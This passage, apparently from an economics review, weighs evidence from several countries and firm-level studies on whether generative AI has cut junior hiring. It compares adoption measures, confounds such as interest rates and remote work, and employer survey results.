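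The people in the data also differ. The payroll records cover only American employers that use ADP, whereas Lambert and Schindler cover several countries. Applying both definitions of junior to the same hiring records would show how much of the conflict comes from the definitions and how much from the data. If remote work is the cause, junior hiring should recover first at companies that bring staff back to the office. Neither study has shown whether it does.

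### France: fewer hires and fewer departures

*Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues (French central bank, October 2026), reports that since the end of 2022, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in the occupations whose tasks generative AI can most easily perform or assist. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* gives the age range as 21 to 29 and the decline as 75,000 permanent contracts a year. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports a 28 percent fall in junior hiring in office occupations.

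According to the second article's headline, AI replaces remote workers first, because jobs that are easier to do from home are easier to automate. Because of this overlap between remote work and AI exposure, the French figures could reflect remote work instead. Counting all 75,000 contracts as lost to AI also assumes that hiring in exposed occupations would not otherwise have fallen.

The most informative French finding may be that fewer people are leaving permanent jobs as well. If a company keeps 100 permanent staff and 12 leave each year, it hires 12 replacements. If only 8 leave, it hires 8. Hiring falls by a third, even though the company is the same size and no work has been automated. This hurts young people most because they are the ones looking for a first permanent job. American payroll records also show fewer hires and fewer departures.

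A fall in departures could explain the gap between exposed and other occupations only if departures fell more in the exposed ones. That is plausible in a weak market for office jobs, where staff who might have moved to a better job stay where they are. A rise in temporary contracts could also reduce permanent hiring without reducing work for young people. The Banque de France found no significant difference in total employment between firms that report intensive use of AI and other firms, so the change so far has been more in who gets hired than in how many people work.

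Programming jobs in France offer somewhat better evidence of an AI effect. Insee (2026), the national statistics office, reports that employment in computer programming has fallen over the past two years in both France and the United States, apparently mainly among young entrants, while the industry's output has kept rising. Weaker demand for software should have reduced output too. But overhiring in 2021 could also explain the pattern, because a company with more programmers than it needs can increase output without replacing those who leave.

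### Canada, Sweden and the shocks every country shared

Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI caused the decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Hiring of young people also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, so looking only at exposed jobs could make the wider decline seem like an effect of AI.

A fall in hiring for both more and less exposed jobs suggests a broader cause than AI, such as a weak economy, although AI may still have reduced hiring in a few occupations. If AI makes office work harder to find, young Canadians may apply for less exposed jobs in shops and warehouses instead. That would make those jobs harder to get, but it wouldn't give employers a reason to fill fewer of them.

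Örebro University's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (2026) links the overall fall in Swedish job adverts mainly to a weaker economy. In fields related to AI, however, younger people are finding it harder to get work while employment of older workers is rising. This pattern resembles the one in the American payroll data. A general downturn doesn't easily explain why older workers in the same fields gained jobs.

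Similar results from Britain, France and Sweden make purely American explanations, such as the tax rule on software development, less likely. They are much weaker evidence that the cause is AI rather than remote work or interest rates. Every one of these countries went through the same events in nearly the same order, so five countries with the same pattern are closer to one observation than to five. Offices closed in 2020. The Bank of England began raising interest rates in December 2021, the Bank of Canada in March 2022 and the European Central Bank in July 2022, and ChatGPT was released in November 2022.

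Comparing countries would be more informative if they differed in only one of these causes. For example, two countries might have similar remote working and interest rates but very different use of AI. If AI is the cause, hiring for jobs exposed to it should have fallen further in the country that uses it more. Britain and the United States are a poor pair for this test because their use of AI is too similar. By early 2026, 36 percent of British workers and 43 percent of American workers reported using generative AI at work, according to a survey that Henseke and colleagues cite. AI use varies far more between employers in the same country.

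## Firms that adopt AI compared with firms that do not

Frank and colleagues recommend comparing employers that use AI with similar employers that don't, which tests AI's effect more directly than exposure scores can. The largest studies of this kind have reached different results. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) found that American firms that adopted AI hired fewer junior staff. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) found almost no effect on jobs or pay in Denmark, and Liu and Webber found no fall in American firms' total job postings.

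### Why adopters are a misleading sample

Firms choose whether to adopt AI, and growing firms have more money to try it. In the 2010s, American firms that invested in AI grew faster in sales and employment than other firms, according to research that Hosseini and Lichtinger cite. If those firms would have grown anyway, comparing them with others makes AI look good for jobs even if it replaced some of their staff. The comparison can also make AI look worse for jobs than it is, because many technology companies adopted generative AI early and had over-hired in 2021, so their later cuts could be mistaken for an effect of AI.

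Errors in measuring adoption usually make an effect look smaller than it is. Suppose AI reduces hiring by 10 percent wherever people use it, but half of the firms classified as non-adopters have staff who use ChatGPT. Hiring then falls by 5 percent in the comparison group, and the measured gap is about 5 percent (0.90 / 0.95 = 0.947) instead of 10.

AI can also affect firms that never use it. In a hypothetical example, two insurers have 100 employees each. One adopts AI, cuts its prices and grows to 105 employees, while the other loses customers and shrinks to 90. The adopter now has 17 percent more staff than its rival (105 / 90 = 1.17), although the two firms together have lost 5 jobs. If the adopter also stops paying an outside agency to write its brochures, the resulting loss is at the agency, not at either insurer. Economists call this the missing intercept problem, because comparing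 adopters with non-adopters measures the difference between them but not the overall change in employment.

*Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Acemoglu and colleagues, 2022) used American job adverts from 2010 to 2018, before ChatGPT. Workplaces with more tasks suited to the AI of that time reduced their hiring for non-AI jobs, but the study found no effect on employment or wages across whole occupations or industries. The losses may have been too small to detect in national data, or other workplaces may have made up for them.

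### A million firms and their total postings

Liu and Webber, who work at the Federal Reserve Board in Washington, tested whether AI adoption predicts how many jobs a firm advertises later. Their data run from September 2023 to November 2025. In simplified form, they estimated

ln(postings of firm i in month t) = β × adoption of AI k months earlier + controls,

where k is 1, 3, 6 or 12. The controls remove changes common to all firms in a month and, in the main firm-level test, each firm's usual number of postings.

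That test covers 1.05 million firms and infers adoption from job adverts. It measures the share of a firm's adverts that ask for experience with AI or machine learning. The coefficient β compares a firm where every advert asks for such experience with one where none does, but the average share is only 1.6 percent. For a lag of one month, the effect at the average share is

0.082 × 0.016 = 0.0013, or about 0.13 percent.

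A firm that posts 1,000 jobs a month would post about one more.

| Lag | Coefficient | Effect at a 1.6% share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.082 | +0.13% |
| 3 months | 0.056 | +0.09% |
| 6 months | 0.028 | +0.04% |
| 12 months | −0.0002 | 0.00% |

If AI were creating or replacing jobs, its effect should grow as firms learn to use it. The estimates shrink instead, which suggests that firms look for AI specialists in months when they are also hiring many other people. Liu and Webber don't interpret the small increase as an effect of AI either.

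They call these results precisely estimated null effects, but the precision applies to recruiting AI specialists. A bank may give every employee a chatbot but ask for AI experience in only 1 percent of its job adverts. Multiplying by that 1 percent would greatly understate how much the bank uses AI, and possibly how much AI affects its hiring.

The logarithm causes another problem. Zero has no logarithm, so months without postings drop out. The average firm contributes only about seven of a possible 27 months. A firm that adopted AI and then stopped advertising jobs would disappear from the estimate. Liu and Webber got similar results with the raw number of postings, but that addresses the problem only if they counted the empty months as zeros.

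They also compared 72 industries, using the Census Bureau's survey of whether businesses use AI or plan to. This measures adoption more directly, but the estimates are much less precise. With a six-month lag, the coefficient for current use is −0.03, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about −0.40 to 0.34. At the average adoption rate of 10 percent, that interval corresponds to anything from a 4 percent fall in postings to a 3 percent rise. Four of the eight industry estimates are consistent with a fall as large as the 2.6 percent that the Dallas Fed attributed to automation in Texas.

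Total postings can also stay level while postings for particular occupations fall. Suppose an insurer that advertised 40 jobs for claims handlers and 60 other jobs now advertises 30 and 70. Its total hasn't changed, but it advertises a quarter fewer jobs for claims handlers. Liu and Webber make the same point about their results. The Dallas Fed's finding that postings for automatable occupations fell even among surviving firms could therefore be right as well.

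### Junior staff at firms that recruit for AI

Hosseini and Lichtinger, economists at Harvard, counted junior and senior staff separately, using LinkedIn profiles and job adverts from Revelio Labs. They classed a firm as an adopter if it had ever advertised for a "GenAI integrator", someone who would build generative AI into the firm's work. To find these adverts, they searched 199 million for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "prompt engineering", then used a language model to identify which were for integrator jobs. By March 2025, 10,433 of the 281,111 firms in the sample had posted at least one.

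The version that Hosseini and Lichtinger presented in September 2025 covered nearly 62 million workers at 285,000 firms. They downloaded the LinkedIn profiles again for the May 2026 version because people often add a new job months after starting it.

From 2015 to 2022, junior employment followed the same trend at the adopters as at other firms. It then fell behind at the adopters, and the gap reached about 9 percent by mid-2024. Senior employment had been growing faster at the adopters for years and continued to do so. Comparing juniors with seniors at the same firm also gives a gap of about 9 percent. That comparison removes firm-wide shocks, as the Stanford payroll study's within-firm estimates do. At the adopters, junior employment also fell by about 7 percent in highly exposed occupations relative to less exposed ones.

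Junior employment fell at adopters because they hired fewer juniors, even though fewer juniors left. Hosseini and Lichtinger estimate that each adopter hired 4.0 fewer juniors a quarter, and they call this a reduction of about 80 percent from an average of 5.06. But 5.06 appears to be the average for all firms, and adopters are about five times as large as the rest. Adopters made about 30 hires a quarter, roughly half of them junior, so the reduction is closer to 27 percent (4 / 15).

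Even that may be too high, because the estimate compares numbers of hires instead of percentage changes. If every firm cut junior hiring by 20 percent for reasons unrelated to AI, an adopter would go from 15 hires to 12 and a typical non-adopter from about 4 to 3.2. The adopter would still lose 2.2 more hires than the non-adopter. The 9 percent fall in employment doesn't have this problem, because it was estimated using logarithms, which compare proportional changes.

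### When the fall began

Junior employment started to fall in the first quarter of 2023, before most adopters had advertised for an integrator. Only about 30 firms a month posted their first such advert between September 2021 and the end of 2022, a total of about 500 firms, or 5 percent of eventual adopters.

Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring juniors because they expected AI to do the work soon. Mentions of AI in companies' calls with investors had tripled by the second quarter of 2023, so managers were paying attention to it. But in the experiment that Frank and colleagues cite, employers who saw evidence of what AI can do didn't change their hiring plans.

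An event study that uses each firm's own adoption date gives stronger evidence. Junior employment shows no unusual trend in the two years before a firm's first integrator advert. It begins to fall about two quarters after the advert and is 8 percent lower after two years. Interest rates can't easily explain this, because their rises don't coincide with each firm's first advert.

But the event study doesn't fit well with the 9 percent gap. By mid-2024 many of the eventual adopters had not yet posted an integrator advert, and few had posted one more than a year earlier. If the effect takes two years to reach 8 percent, adoption alone could not have put the whole group 9 percent behind by then. Expectations of AI or the end of the hiring boom may have caused much of the gap, but then the event study should show junior employment falling before firms adopted. It could miss such a fall if its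 comparison group includes firms that were about to adopt.

Adopters also differ from other firms in ways that matter for the hiring slump:

| | Adopters | Other firms |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of employees | 546 | 108 |
| Share of firms in the information industry | 24% | 6% |
| Junior share of staff | 41% | 55% |
| Share of juniors in highly exposed jobs | 47% | 22% |

The result holds after controlling for changes in junior and senior employment in each industry, so the technology slump as a whole can't explain it. Hosseini and Lichtinger also examined unexpected interest-rate changes between 2015 and 2021, and found that junior employment didn't fall more at adopters than at other firms after a surprise increase. But those surprises were small compared with the increases of 2022, so the test is only moderate evidence that interest rates don't explain the result.

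### Danish workplaces that encourage chatbots

Humlum and Vestergaard measured AI adoption by surveying 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces in late 2024. The workers were in 11 exposed occupations, including software developers, accountants, journalists and customer support staff. Humlum and Vestergaard linked the answers to official monthly records of pay and hours up to December 2024. Denmark is a useful comparison for the United States because its employers can hire and dismiss people about as easily and its workers use AI about as much.

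People who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement earned about 9 percent more than similar people who neither used them nor were encouraged to, but they also earned more before ChatGPT's release. A difference-in-differences analysis shows no change in their relative earnings or hours after the release, and rules out average effects larger than 2 percent. The result is the same for daily users and for those who say chatbots save them more than an hour a day.

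Everyone in the survey was working in one of the 11 occupations in June 2024, so these results for individuals don't capture jobs that employers never filled. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore also compared workplaces. About 43 percent of employers encouraged staff to use chatbots, and total hours at those workplaces changed by no more than 2 percent relative to other workplaces. The share of early-career workers changed by no more than a third of a percentage point.

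Denmark also had a fall in early-career employment in several exposed occupations. Across the 11 occupations, early-career workers' share of jobs fell by about 0.6 points from roughly 8 percent between October 2022 and December 2024. Even if every workplace that encourages chatbots had the largest loss the estimates allow, the contribution to the total would be

0.43 × 0.33 = 0.14 points,

or less than a quarter of the fall.

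That calculation assumes that AI had no effect at the other workplaces, but their staff used chatbots as well. Where employers offered no encouragement, software or training, 41 percent of workers had used a chatbot at work and 7 percent did so daily. Where employers offered all three, 93 percent had used one and 28 percent did so daily. The study therefore compares heavier use with lighter use and cannot detect effects common to both groups, such as a hiring freeze at employers of both kinds that expected AI to improve.

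Humlum and Vestergaard think such wider effects are small, partly because 99.5 percent of people who don't use chatbots say AI has not changed their earnings, but people who never got a job weren't asked. The Danish comparison has one clear advantage over the American one, which is that its adopters resemble other firms much more closely. Within an occupation, characteristics such as a firm's age, size and productivity explain only 1.3 percent of the variation in whether employers encourage chatbot use.

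The conclusion of *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* has changed little since the first version. In 2025, Humlum and Vestergaard called the economic impact minimal, and del Rio-Chanona and colleagues reported that the study found effects smaller than 1 percent. The 2026 version allows for effects of up to 2 percent and pays more attention to people who change occupation. Chatbot users were more likely to change occupation, and the earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points more than those of other employed Danes. Changing jobs often raises pay anyway, so AI may not explain all of the difference.

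The Danish records end two months before Anthropic launched Claude Code, and the American résumé data end one month after the launch, so neither study provides much evidence about coding agents.

### Which results conflict

The Danish result for earnings and the American result for junior hiring can both be true, because a firm can stop recruiting graduates without changing the pay or hours of the people it already employs.

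The results for early-career jobs are harder to reconcile. If Danish adopters had lost 9 percent of their early-career workers, the share of such workers would have fallen by about 0.7 percentage points (0.09 × 8), twice the largest fall consistent with the Danish estimates. The two studies define junior workers differently, but their different definitions of adoption probably matter more. Encouraging staff to use a chatbot costs an employer almost nothing, and 43 percent of Danish employers did it. Only 3.7 percent of the American firms had advertised for an integrator, and those firms may have been reorganising their work much more thoroughly.

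This explanation has a weakness, because Danish workplaces that combined encouragement with training and their own chatbot software also showed no loss of early-career jobs. The American fall might reflect something else about large firms with many exposed junior jobs. Researchers could test whether the definition of adoption accounts for the difference by identifying job adverts for AI integrators in Denmark and linking them to the official records.

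The two American studies also conflict over total postings. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that adopters' postings fell significantly relative to other firms' from the first quarter of 2023, while Liu and Webber found no fall. Liu and Webber's data begin in September 2023, so they exclude the first months of that decline. Liu and Webber also compare each firm with itself over time, whereas Hosseini and Lichtinger compare all eventual adopters with all other firms. That second comparison starts near the peak of the boom and does not control for industry. Many adopters are technology companies, so the end of the boom could explain much of the fall in their postings.

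### Adverts that ask for different work

Employers can also respond to AI by changing what a job involves. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, sampled 9.4 million of the 188 million American job adverts that Lightcast collected between January 2021 and June 2025. They used a language model to list the tasks in each advert and classify them by whether generative AI could greatly reduce the time they take. Each advert therefore has its own exposure score, so two adverts for accountants can have different scores.

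Average exposure falls if employers advertise fewer exposed jobs, which Wang and colleagues call reallocation, or if they remove exposed tasks from the jobs they still advertise, which they call redesign. An invented economy with two occupations shows how to separate them:

| | Share of adverts, before | Share, after | Exposure, before | Exposure, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountants | 50% | 40% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
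| Nurses | 50% | 60% | 0.20 | 0.15 |

Average exposure falls by 0.07, from 0.40 to 0.33. Reallocation accounts for 57 percent of the fall, since exposure would have fallen by 0.04 if only the shares of adverts had changed. Redesign accounts for 36 percent, since exposure would have fallen by 0.025 if only the nurses' tasks had changed. The remaining 0.005 arises because nursing adverts became more common and less exposed at the same time.

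In the real data, reallocation accounts for 52 percent of the decline in exposure from the third quarter of 2023 onward, redesign for 39.5 percent, and the combination of the two for the other 8.5 percent. Reallocation accounts for about 71 percent of the decline in senior jobs, while both reallocation and redesign contributed to the decline in junior jobs.

The reallocation figure adds little evidence that AI reduced postings, because interest rates or over-hiring could also have caused the shift away from exposed occupations. Average exposure also peaked in early 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Redesign is more informative, since higher interest rates give an employer no obvious reason to remove report-writing from an accountant's advert. But employers have also begun to write adverts with AI, and those adverts were more generic in Wiles and Horton's experiment, so some tasks may have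 disappeared from the adverts while remaining part of the job.

Wang and colleagues don't observe which firms use AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger compared adopters with other firms in a smaller sample of about 1,000 firms, and found that exposed tasks disappeared faster from adopters' junior adverts. The difference was only marginally significant, and senior adverts showed no such change. This fits the idea that AI is taking over beginners' tasks, but a larger sample would make the evidence more convincing.

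### What employers say

The New York Fed asks firms in its region every August how they have responded to AI. Liberty Street Economics published the latest results in *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026) and the earlier ones in *Are Businesses Scaling Back Hiring Due to AI?* (2025). The questions about staff cover the previous six months.

| Service firms | August 2025 | August 2026 |
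|---|---|---|
| Use AI | 40% | 61% |
| Of those using AI: retrained workers | just over a third | just over a third |
| Hired fewer workers because of AI | 12% | 15% |
| Hired more workers because of AI | 11% | 13% |
| Laid off workers because of AI | 1% | 4% |

Among service firms that use AI, the percentages that hired more or fewer people because of it have barely changed, but many more firms now use AI. As a share of all service firms, those that hired fewer people because of AI rose from about 5 percent (0.40 × 12) to 9 percent (0.61 × 15), and those that hired more rose from about 4 to 8 percent. Fifty-one percent of manufacturers now use AI. None reported layoffs because of it, and only a handful reported hiring less.

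About as many firms are hiring more people as are hiring fewer, but the jobs gained and lost may not balance. A bank that recruits 200 fewer graduates counts the same as a design studio that hires one AI specialist. AI use is also still limited at most of these employers. At the typical service firm that uses AI, only 17 percent of workers do.

Managers' explanations need some caution too. Brookings points out that a chief executive would rather credit AI for a hiring freeze than admit to over-hiring after the pandemic. That incentive is probably weaker in a survey by a regional Federal Reserve bank than in a public announcement. But even in a survey, managers may not know how many people they would have hired without AI.

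Their forecasts have tended to be too gloomy. In 2024, about 13 percent of service firms using AI expected to lay people off because of it within six months, yet only 1 percent reported such layoffs in August 2025. That year 13 percent again expected layoffs, and 4 percent reported them in August 2026. The forecasts covered the six months after each survey and the later reports covered the six months before the next one, so layoffs in the first half of each year could have gone uncounted. In May 2026, nearly half of businesses in the St. Louis Fed's district expected no noticeable effect of AI on staffing over the next year, according to TechInformed's *Is AI actually replacing workers, or just changing what they do?*
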